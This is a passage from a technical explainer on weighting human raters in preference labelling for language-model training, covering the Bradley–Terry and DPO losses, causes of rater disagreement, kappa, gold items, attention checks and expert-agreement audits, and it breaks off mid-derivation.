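# Weighting human raters by accuracy, expert agreement and response speed in preference labelling

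## What is a preference-labelling system, and why would it weight its raters?

Preference labelling means paying people to compare an AI model's outputs and say which they prefer. Developers use the answers to train language models towards qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to write as rules, such as tact or readability. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare outputs are called raters (many papers say "annotators"), and a rater's judgement of which output is better is called a preference label.

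Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Some raters read both outputs closely, some skim, and some lack the background to judge a proof or a piece of code. A system can count every label equally despite these differences, or it can give each rater a quality score, which summarises how far to trust that rater's labels. It then uses the score to set a rater weight, which determines how much those labels count.

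### From one comparison to a trained model

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) discusses a prompt in which a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. One response goes back to board games, while the other suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. A rater reads the prompt and both responses and picks one response. The dataset then gains a record containing the prompt *x*, the preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* (w for winner) and the rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>*.

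Real pipelines have extra steps. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker Nvidia. The team had two different models answer each prompt and sent the pair of responses to three to five raters. Each rater chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team kept the three labels that agreed most with one another and dropped the comparison if those three lay more than two points apart. It then averaged the three and rounded. If the result was zero, the team recorded a tie and left the comparison out of training.

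In RLHF the labels first go into a reward model, a model that learns to predict which output people prefer. It gives every response a score *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the dancing-and-hiking response scores 2 and the board-games response scores 1. Then e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72, and 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will prefer the dancing-and-hiking response. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of three gives 95%.

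Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x,y<sub>l</sub>)). The size of the correction from each label is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner. With the scores above, a label for dancing produces a correction of 0.27 and a label for board games produces one of 0.73. Once a model has begun to learn the right order, as in this example, a wrong label produces a correction almost three times as large as a right one does.

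The developer then generates new responses with the language model, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with strength β limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the best possible model under that drift penalty gives each response its original probability multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup>, up to a normalising factor. Solving for *r* expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities. The normalising factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference of two rewards. What remains is a loss that needs only the labelled pairs:

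$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

𝔼 is the average over the labelled pairs, and *h* replaces the reward. π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response given the prompt, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence. Mislabelled pairs therefore get the same extra influence as they do in a reward model.

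Both routes are still in use. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a reward model instead of DPO so that the language model trains on its own fresh outputs rather than a fixed set of old pairs. The reward model is an existing public one, which avoids the cost of new labels.

Neither loss has a term for who produced a label. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that if five raters split three to two, standard training treats the majority's choice exactly like a unanimous one. Whether that matters depends on why the other two raters disagreed.

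### Four reasons why raters disagree

Carelessness is the obvious reason, since a tired or hurried rater may click without reading. In Anthropic-HH, the widely used public dataset that contains the board-games prompt, the recorded winner is the response that went back to board games. Yeh and colleagues looked for labels like this by scoring the dataset with eight highly ranked reward models, and on about 7% of comparisons all eight contradicted the human label. Three people then re-labelled a sample of 40 from that group. The team attributed 64% of the cases where the majority also disagreed with the original label to plain mislabelling. The sample is small, and a wrong label does not show whether the rater was careless or lacked the knowledge to judge.

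Raters may also lack the skill to judge correctly, even when they try hard. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, cite a finding that untrained raters could tell GPT-3's text from human writing only at chance level. For the technical parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues wanted raters with a relevant degree (for science) or experience as software engineers (for code). Errors caused by lack of skill can be worse than random guesses because they may not cancel out across raters. The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data. If most raters share this preference, hiring more of them only makes the wrong label look more reliable.

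Some pairs are near ties, where neither response is much better than the other. In some of the pairs that Yeh and colleagues examined, both responses gave harmful advice, but the original format still required raters to pick one. Guidelines can produce agreement on ties by convention, as when Wang and colleagues told raters to lean slightly towards the shorter response. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that on some content, such as a routine greeting, raters have no preference at all and answer only because the task requires it.

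Finally, people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several labels per comparison and found that raters split by more than a slight leaning on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. For a prompt asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word response was better than a 53-word one. The team judged that more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. They inferred these causes from the text of the responses, without watching anyone work, so a careless click on a pair that also differed in length would look like a difference in taste.

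One study found mostly mistakes and the other mostly differences in taste, but they sampled different data. Yeh and colleagues' 64% comes from labels that every reward model had contradicted, which are more likely to be mistakes. Zhang and colleagues took pairs on which raters had split, and these include many matters of opinion. Neither figure measures the share of bad labels in a typical dataset.

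Whether weighting can help depends on why raters disagree. Giving careless or unskilled raters less weight removes error. When two options are nearly tied, even a better rater has no right answer to give, and a "both equal" button would help more. When raters differ in taste, weighting can do harm, since it may discount people merely for disagreeing with the majority.

### A rater who sometimes tosses a coin

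Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, reduce careful and careless work to one number. In their model a rater judges an item with care with probability η, the commitment level, and otherwise picks a response at random. Let *p* be the probability that a careful rater, drawn from the population, prefers the first response. Then

$$P(\text{rater picks } y_1) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

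The value of *p* reflects differences in taste and near ties, while η reflects carelessness. For the earlier pair with *p* = 0.73, a fully committed rater picks the dancing 73% of the time, a rater with η = 0.8 about 68%, one with η = 0.5 about 62%, and someone who only guesses 50%.

Given enough labels, guessing of this kind shrinks the difference between two responses but never reverses their order. In the example, the true gap in reward was 1. A reward model fitted to labels from raters with η = 0.8 would learn a gap of about 0.78, and with η = 0.5 about 0.47. With only a few labels per comparison, chance can easily hide a gap that small.

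On a perfect tie (*p* = 0.5), the right-hand side of the formula equals one half whatever η is, so the most diligent rater and the laziest produce labels with the same statistics. Any check on raters therefore has to use comparisons with a clear answer.

Liu and colleagues' simplified model gives each rater a single η for all items, although attention surely drops on long or dull ones. It also cannot represent a rater who works carefully but is consistently wrong, because it treats every label that departs from *p* as a fair coin toss.

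### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest way to compare two raters is raw agreement, the share of items on which they give the same label. Its weakness is that two people who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026) describes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table shows two invented pairs of raters, each with 100 comparisons and with disagreements split evenly between the two directions.

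| | Ana and Ben | Cal and Dee |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first response | 40 | 80 |
| Both choose the second response | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement (*P<sub>o</sub>*) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement expected by chance (*P<sub>e</sub>*) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Cal and Dee each pick the first response 90 times in 100. Two people with that habit would agree on about 82 comparisons without reading any of them, so Cal and Dee's 80 agreements are no better than chance. However, kappa's correction for chance can be too large. If the first response really was better nine times in ten, Cal and Dee may be decent raters with a poor kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Shuffling the order of the responses keeps the two labels balanced and largely avoids this problem. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters. For graded scales,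 a weighted version of kappa counts a disagreement between −3 and +3 far more heavily than one between −1 and +1. Researchers describe ranges of kappa with words like "moderate" and "substantial", but James notes that they do not all accept the same thresholds.

Kappa also depends heavily on the items. In the coin-toss model with shuffled responses, two raters with η = 0.8 reach a kappa of 0.64 on comparisons where every careful person would choose the same way. The same raters, working just as hard, reach 0.10 when careful people split 70 to 30.

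Filtering also affects the agreement figure. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, calculated after they removed outlying labels and disputed comparisons. Zhang and colleagues kept all labels and got 0.389 on HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, and 0.268 on another dataset, MultiPref. The datasets differ in other ways, so filtering does not explain the whole gap, but a kappa calculated after removing disagreements is a poor measure of how well the raters originally agreed.

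### What a quality score is for

A system can use a quality score in four ways, and a score good enough for one may be too crude for another.

The gentlest approach is to weight labels. Suppose three raters with a weight of 0.5 prefer response A and two with a weight of 0.9 prefer response B. A wins a plain vote by three to two, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 1.5. Training can also use the weight directly, by multiplying a comparison's term in the loss by it. Huang and colleagues do this with DPO, using reliability scores estimated from the labels alone. Their multiplier ranges from one half, for an even split among reliable raters, up towards one for consensus, so the model still learns from disputed comparisons.

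Removing a rater is the same as giving them a weight of zero, and it can change the majority judgements in a dataset. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority judgement flipped on 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't show that the new judgements are better.

Scores can also be used to decide which raters to hire. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of people's preferences among images, candidates had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly before they could start. The correct answers came from a set labelled by 20 professional artists. A test like this takes little time, but it can't catch raters who work carefully on it and become careless afterwards.

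Setting pay is the most delicate use of rater scores, because people who did nothing wrong then lose money to noise in the score. Liu and colleagues consider contracts that pay a bonus to raters whose measured quality passes a threshold, and others in which pay rises steadily with measured quality. In one example, they set a target of full commitment on 95% of items and a penalty below 80%. Many projects don't tie pay to scores. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the vendor fixed hourly rates of $28 to $90 in advance, based on education and country, and the instructions asked raters for their own opinion.

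The score may combine several measures. Gold items are comparisons with known answers that the system mixes into the ordinary work, and accuracy on gold items is the share a rater labels correctly. Expert agreement is the share of items on which a rater and a designated expert give the same label. "Temporal consistency" can mean either repeat consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same label when an item is repeated, or pace stability, which is how steady the rater's response times are across items and sessions. Response time is the interval between an item's appearance and the label. A system may treat quick answers as less reliable and apply a speed penalty, which reduces the weight of a label or a rater for a short response time.

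## How much does accuracy on items with known answers reveal about a rater?

Gold items, which are items with known answers, come from crowdsourcing, where work is split into small paid tasks for people online. Much of that work has right answers, such as whether a photograph contains a face, so a developer can use a few gold items to check who is paying attention. Many preference comparisons have no answer that every careful person would give, so a developer who wants gold items has to find comparisons that have one.

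### Making, hiding and scoring gold items

Someone has to decide the correct answers before rating starts. For *SemStyle* (2018), a system that writes image captions in a chosen style, the researchers labelled a small set of captions they considered clear examples and used them as gold items, meaning items with known answers. They rewrote or removed items that raters kept getting wrong, and raters could also challenge an answer. To get more gold items, the researchers added items on which all three raters had agreed. CrowdFlower, the platform they used, never showed a gold item to the same person twice, so the number of gold items limited how much work each rater could do. Raters had to get at least 70% of the gold items right. Reusing unanimous items takes little effort, but it favours easy ones, and if all three raters make the same mistake, the wrong answer is recorded as correct.

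Gold items also have to look like the other items, since raters who spot them can work carefully on those and carelessly on the rest. *Crowd-OM* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2027) describes a system in which raters decide whether two entries from different databases mean the same thing. The system mixes unmarked gold pairs in with the others. The proportion of gold pairs with similar names is the same whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", so that neither answer is easier to get right.

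A tie can also serve as the known answer. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes an experiment that asked people which of two if–then rules they found more plausible. In the test pairs, the rules differed only in the order of their conditions, so a careful rater should have no preference, and someone who always picks the left-hand rule fails. Such pairs work only if raters can report a tie, because otherwise careful raters have to pick a side too.

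Developers usually keep gold hidden from raters, but they can also use it to teach them. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked people to draw boxes around all the faces in a photograph and tested five ways of improving their work, including bonuses and extra pay for crowded photographs. Only "visible gold", test items that tell raters how they did, helped. The best version raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with using no visible gold. However, a score from visible gold partly measures how quickly someone learns from feedback, and the examples may push raters towards particular answers.

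Every gold item also takes up paid time that could have gone to labelling a new item. In an experiment on rating computer-written questions, *QAScore* (2022) used 9 of the 20 items in each batch for quality control, including repeats and deliberately bad questions.

### What accuracy implies about commitment

Call an item certain if every careful person would pick the same response. In the coin-toss model, a rater with commitment level η is always right about such an item when taking care, and right half the time when guessing:

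$$P(\text{correct}) = \eta \cdot 1 + (1-\eta)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\eta}{2}$$

Solving this for η gives η = 2 × accuracy − 1. A rater who gets 90% of certain items right has an estimated η of 0.8. One who gets 70%, the pass mark in *SemStyle*, has an estimated η of 0.4 and is guessing on most items. Qiang and colleagues use accuracy itself as the rater weight. On two-way choices, this gives poor raters too much weight, since a pure guesser gets half the weight of a perfect rater.

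All this assumes that the developer knows the rater's true accuracy, and a short test gives only a rough idea of it. Suppose a rater gets 18 of 20 gold items right. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for the range of true accuracies that fit such a result:

$$\frac{\hat{a} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of gold items, *â* is the share the rater got right, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *n* = 20 and *â* = 0.9, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, which corresponds to a commitment between 0.40 and 0.94. This score could come from someone who guesses on most items or someone who almost never does. With 180 right out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

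Pass marks have the same problem. The table shows the chance that raters with different levels of commitment pass a lenient test and a strict test, both made up of items whose answers are certain.

| Commitment level (η) | Expected accuracy | At least 14 of 20 right | 29 right in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guessing) | 50% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 79% | 0.02% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 99.8% | 4.7% |
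| 0.95 | 97.5% | almost 100% | 48% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lenient test stops nearly all pure guessers but passes most people who guess half the time. Passing the strict test, with 29 correct answers in a row, is strong evidence that η is above 0.8, since a rater at that level does so less than 5% of the time. But the strict test fails about half of raters at 0.95, which Liu and colleagues gave as an example of a good target. No pass mark on a test this short can reliably separate raters at 0.8 from raters at 0.95.

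### How many gold items are enough?

For a rater with η = 0.8, estimating η to within 0.1 either way takes about 140 items whose answers are certain. If only 70% of careful people would choose the official answer, it takes about 2,150 items, because expected accuracy becomes ½ + 0.2η and ranges only from 50% for pure guessing to 70% for full commitment. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated how many labels an inspector must check to recognise a fully committed rater. Even an ideal inspector needed 100 to 500 labels per rater on three public datasets with many close calls, but far fewer on a dataset with clearer pairs.

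Few projects can spare 140 gold items per rater, and for some purposes they don't need to. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many control items give the most accurate combined answers when each rater can answer only a fixed number of items. If a rater answers ℓ items and *k* of them are gold, the average error on the rest is proportional to

$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{\ell - k}$$

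Giving a rater more gold items, whose answers are already known, reduces the uncertainty about the rater's bias, which shrinks as 1/*k* for *k* gold items, but it leaves fewer useful answers. The best *k* is close to the square root of ℓ, the total number of items the rater answers, so a rater who answers 100 items should see about ten gold ones. The best number is lower if the system also scores raters by how well they agree with one another.

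The formula comes from a model of numerical estimates, such as the price of a household item, so it's only a rough guide for two-way comparisons. It also concerns the dataset as a whole rather than individual raters. For someone who labels 1,000 comparisons, it suggests about 32 gold items, and a score of 29 out of 32 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 97%. That is precise enough to spot a pure guesser and may be enough for weighting labels, where errors about individual raters partly average out, but it is a poor basis for cutting one person's pay.

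Choosing which raters to keep also takes more questions with known answers than a short quiz provides. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) tested several rules for selecting the best of 31 simulated raters, and every rule worked better as the number of these control questions rose. In *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) calculated a confidence interval for each rater's error rate and used the intervals to decide whom to remove. This makes raters less likely to be removed for a few early mistakes, because the interval is still wide when they have answered few questions.

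### Letting a reward model pick the gold

Writing gold items by hand is slow, and a project with thousands of raters needs many. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose picking them automatically from the comparisons waiting for labels.

The answer to a test item should be highly certain, which rules out near ties. The item should also have the same format and source as ordinary items, so that raters treat it the same way. If raters can recognize the test items, the score measures only how they behave when they know someone is checking.

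To find certain items, the method takes an existing reward model's estimate *p̂* of the probability that people prefer the first response. The certainty of the comparison is then

$$c = 2\,\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is 0 for a predicted tie and close to 1 when the model strongly favours one side. A difference of one point in reward gives *c* = 0.46, and a difference of three points gives 0.91. The developer ranks the comparisons by *c*, takes as many as needed from the top, and uses the model's choice as the answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred gold items, and suggest that experts check the model's selection.

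The team tested the idea on six preference datasets. For most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where the model was most certain. Two other reward models gave similar results. However, the labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so a match there shows only that two AI models agree.

The two criteria also conflict. The comparisons with the most certain answers are by definition unusual, especially if most of the others are close calls. They may have the same format as ordinary items, but a rater will find them much easier, so the rater's score on them is likely to be higher than their accuracy on everything else.

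### Gold items against attention checks

Survey researchers often use a simpler tool, the attention check, which tests whether someone is reading at all. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) gave three kinds of check to 564 of the platform's top-rated workers, who were paid more than $22 an hour. One kind used obvious statements, such as that the worker would rather eat fruit than paper. Another asked workers whether they had been attentive enough, and the third flagged suspiciously fast completion. Of the 564 workers, 126 (22.3%) failed at least one check.

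This figure probably overstates the problem. Of the failures, 94 were on the question about effort, which people failed unless they chose "strongly agree" for both of its statements, so a modest person who chose "agree" counted as inattentive. Only 31 people (5.5%) failed on the obvious statements. The checks also flagged largely different people, and only six failed all three, so passing one check is weak evidence that a person is careful in general.

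Liu, Cai and colleagues compared attention checks with their own gold items in an experiment on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each of 90 raters chose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about safety. Two of the nine were test items, and raters earned a bonus for getting both right.

Half of the raters saw two real gold items that the reward model had picked. A second reward model gave the expected answer a probability above 0.9999 for both. The other 45 raters saw the same two comparisons with an extra sentence in the prompt that announced an attention check and told them which response to select. The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven ordinary items between raters who passed both test items and raters who missed at least one.

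| Type of test item | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of test separated better raters from worse ones, and the gap was wider for real gold, which makes sense because following an instruction takes less thought than judging which response is safer. Careful raters can also fail an instructed check. The researchers assigned the required answer at random, and in one case it was a response explaining how to use social media to hurt a former partner. A rater who compared the two responses carefully but overlooked the added instruction would have chosen the other one and failed.

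The experiment is too small to establish that real gold works better. With 45 raters in each condition and seven ordinary items per rater, the difference between the two gaps is about four points, but its standard error from chance alone is at least five. The 11-point gap for real gold is better supported, at nearly three standard errors. Two items are still a very crude test, because someone who guesses every time has a one in four chance of passing both.

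The seven ordinary items weren't typical comparisons either. The researchers chose pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded winner a probability above 0.9, so that they could tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy on very clear items predicts accuracy on other fairly clear items, but not how well the same people would do on close comparisons.

### Testing users with a stronger and a weaker model

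A developer can plant items with known answers only when it chooses the questions. Chatbot companies also collect preference labels from users by sometimes showing two responses to a user's own prompt and asking which is better. Nobody knows in advance which response is better, and the company can't ask users to label test questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way round this. The company generates one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, without telling the user which is which. No single comparison has a known answer, but over many comparisons an attentive user should favour the stronger model, while someone who clicks at random will choose each about half the time. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response with average probability μ, then a user with commitment level η picks it with probability

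$$P(\text{picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When μ = 1, this reduces to the gold-item formula. When μ = 0.98, a user with η = 0.8 picks the stronger model 88% of the time. When μ = 0.74, the same user picks it only 69% of the time, much closer to the 50% expected from random clicking. If the two models are equally good, the rate is 50% for every user, so the test can't distinguish reliable users from random clickers.

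Cai and Li estimate η for each user with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. They start with a guess about how commitment varies across all users. In the first step, they use that guess and each user's record to calculate how likely different values of η are for that user. In the second, they revise the guess to fit these results. They repeat both steps until the estimates settle. The company can then keep the labels of users whose η is very likely to be above a chosen level.

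The company can't estimate both η and μ from users' choices alone. Suppose all users pick the stronger model 60% of the time. They might be fully attentive and comparing models of similar quality (η = 1, μ = 0.6), or they might be mostly guessing between a perfect model and a useless one (η = 0.2, μ = 1). The company therefore needs outside information about μ, and Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons.

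They tried the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. They dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive, trained a model on the remaining labels with DPO, and measured how often its answers beat the starting model's.

| μ | All users kept | Least attentive fifth dropped (estimated η) | Users filtered by true η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
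| 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As the formula predicts, the method had no effect when the models were equal in quality. A very large difference in quality makes inattentive users easier to spot, but it also fills the dataset with pairs in which one response is plainly bad. Cai and Li cite earlier work in which such pairs made DPO less effective.

In these simulations, attentive users always chose the response that a reward model scored higher, so none had the unusual tastes that some real users have. Someone who likes short answers might often prefer the weaker model and so look careless. The method also assumes that everyone asks similar kinds of questions. A user who asks only simple ones, which both models answer well, will split their choices about evenly however closely they read. Cai and Li suggest grouping prompts by topic and estimating μ separately for each group, which would help with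 differences in the questions users ask but not with differences in taste.

### Hard items and biased answer keys

A high score on clear items is good evidence that a rater reads the responses, but much weaker evidence of skill. For example, two people labelling mathematical proofs, one with a mathematics degree and one without, will both reject a response that ignores the question, and both could get every clear gold item right. But the rater without the degree may miss a subtle error in a proof that the other notices.

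In the face-labelling study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, accuracy fell steadily as the number of faces in a photograph rose, up to 14. A test using only simple photographs would have overestimated raters' accuracy on crowded ones. Drawing boxes is a different task from comparing two texts, but long responses also demand more effort, and accuracy probably holds up no better on them.

Developers can make harder gold items when the answer can be checked objectively. They could pair a working program with one that fails a rare test case, or plant a single error in a correct proof. Questions of tone or taste have no such check. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference labels range from a strong signal of a stable preference to no signal at all. Gold items can come only from the strong end of that range, so even a perfect gold score doesn't indicate whether a rater's other labels reflect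 preferences they would still hold tomorrow.

Reward models add a further problem when they pick the gold, because their mistakes go into the answer key. If a share *w* of the official answers is wrong, a rater's expected score on otherwise certain items becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\eta}{2}(1 - 2w)$$

If one in ten answers in the key is wrong, a fully committed rater scores 90%, the same score a rater with η = 0.8 would get on a correct key. The problem is worse when the errors follow a pattern. If the reward model scores long, confident responses too highly, raters who share that bias will match the key, and raters who judge those responses correctly will lose points. Weighting raters by these scores then gives more influence to those who repeat the model's bias, and their labels may be used to train the next reward model.

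Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts check the selected items, which would remove many of the wrong answers. The checks wouldn't make the selection representative, because the experts would see only comparisons on which the reward model was already confident. They wouldn't see a pair that any specialist would find easy but that the reward model scores as a tie.

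## What does agreement with experts measure when preferences differ?

Gold items test raters only on comparisons with a clear answer, but an expert audit can test them on their ordinary work. The developer takes a sample of comparisons that a rater has already labelled, asks an expert to label them independently, and calculates the rater's expert agreement. Raters can't spot the test because every comparison looks like ordinary work. However, many ordinary comparisons are close calls or matters of taste, where the expert's label is only another opinion.

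### From researchers to hired specialists

At first, the experts were the researchers. For OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the labelling company Scale AI sometimes checked raters against a small number of labels from the researchers. Raters chose the best of four outputs, so random answers would match 25% of the time. On one summarisation task, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time and with a researcher 38% of the time. On a sentiment task, they agreed with each other 38% of the time and with a researcher 44% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a mismatch in this early work between what researchers wanted and what raters labelled.

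OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), kept only raters who met minimums for speed and agreement with researchers. New raters first did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. On the comparisons with the most researcher labels, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The difference is within the margins of error, so raters had little room to score higher. Researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time only on comparisons they had discussed together. Leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model.

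OpenAI then used agreement to choose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria. Two were how often a candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and about how to rank outputs, each with a soft cut-off at 75%. The other two were the quality of the candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts and the range of groups and topics for which the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The raters selected this way agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

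*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information about how OpenAI chose raters for GPT-4 and later models. Some teams behind recent public datasets have described their methods. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful steps in AI models' written reasoning, the researchers wrote a screening test, gave it to 12 candidates and chose the eight who scored above 60%. The eight raters labelled 691 sentences independently, then worked with the researchers to go through their disagreements and refine the definitions. An AI model labelled the rest of the 56,931 sentences, using the human-labelled ones as examples.

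Other teams have experts do the labelling themselves. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images and text, the team paid specialists $250 an hour and collected three judgements per example. At first, the experts disagreed on 37% of comparisons. This fell to 25% after the team improved the instructions, mainly by telling the experts to focus on major errors and omissions. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the original instructions.

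### Deriving the agreement rate

Liu and colleagues worked out how expert agreement depends on a rater's commitment level, η, in the coin-toss model. As before, *p* is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first response. Let *p<sub>e</sub>* be the probability that the expert prefers it. The rater picks the first response with probability *q* = ½ + η(*p* − ½). If the two people judge independently, they match when both pick the first response or both pick the second:

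$$P(\text{agree}) = q\,p_e + (1-q)(1-p_e) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Now define *c* = 4(*p* − ½)(*p<sub>e</sub>* − ½) for each comparison, and let *c̄* be its average over all the comparisons in the audit. The expected agreement rate is then

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

The value of *c* is 1 when every careful rater and every expert would choose the same response, and the formula then reduces to the one for gold items. The value is 0 when either group is evenly split, and negative when careful raters tend to prefer one response and experts the other.

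Suppose careful raters and experts both prefer the first response with probability 0.7. Then *c* = 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, a rater with η = 0.8 agrees 56.4% of the time, and someone who only guesses agrees 50% of the time. The table shows how many comparisons an audit needs to tell η = 1 from η = 0.8, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

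| Careful raters (*p*) | Experts (*p<sub>e</sub>*) | *c* | Agreement if η = 1 | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 82% | 75.6% | about 440 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.40 | 70% | 66% | about 1,470 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 58% | 56.4% | about 10,300 |

Real projects probably fall in the middle. If the raters in the summarisation project had the same tastes as the researchers, who agreed with one another 73% of the time, then *c̄* would be 0.46. A rater with η = 0.8 would then agree with a researcher 68.4% of the time, and an audit would need about 1,060 comparisons to tell that rater from a fully careful one. On such material, most raters who are fully careful would fall below a firm 75% cut-off, which may be one reason to keep a cut-off soft.

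The agreement rate also depends only on the product of *c̄* and η. A rate of 56.4% fits a rater with η = 0.8 and a *c̄* of 0.16, but it equally fits a fully careful rater with a *c̄* of 0.128, whose tastes are slightly further from the expert's. To tell these raters apart, the developer needs an outside estimate of *c̄*. The obvious one is how often two experts agree with each other, but using it assumes that raters share the experts' tastes.

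### The least an audit could need

Perhaps a cleverer test than counting matches would need fewer labels. Liu and colleagues calculated a limit that no test can beat. An inspector checks *n* labels and must decide whether a rater is at or below a penalty threshold η<sub>0</sub>, or at or above a target η<sub>1</sub>. The inspector can err by passing a rater who is below the threshold or by failing one who has met the target. The probabilities of these two errors add up to at least

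$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-nD}$$

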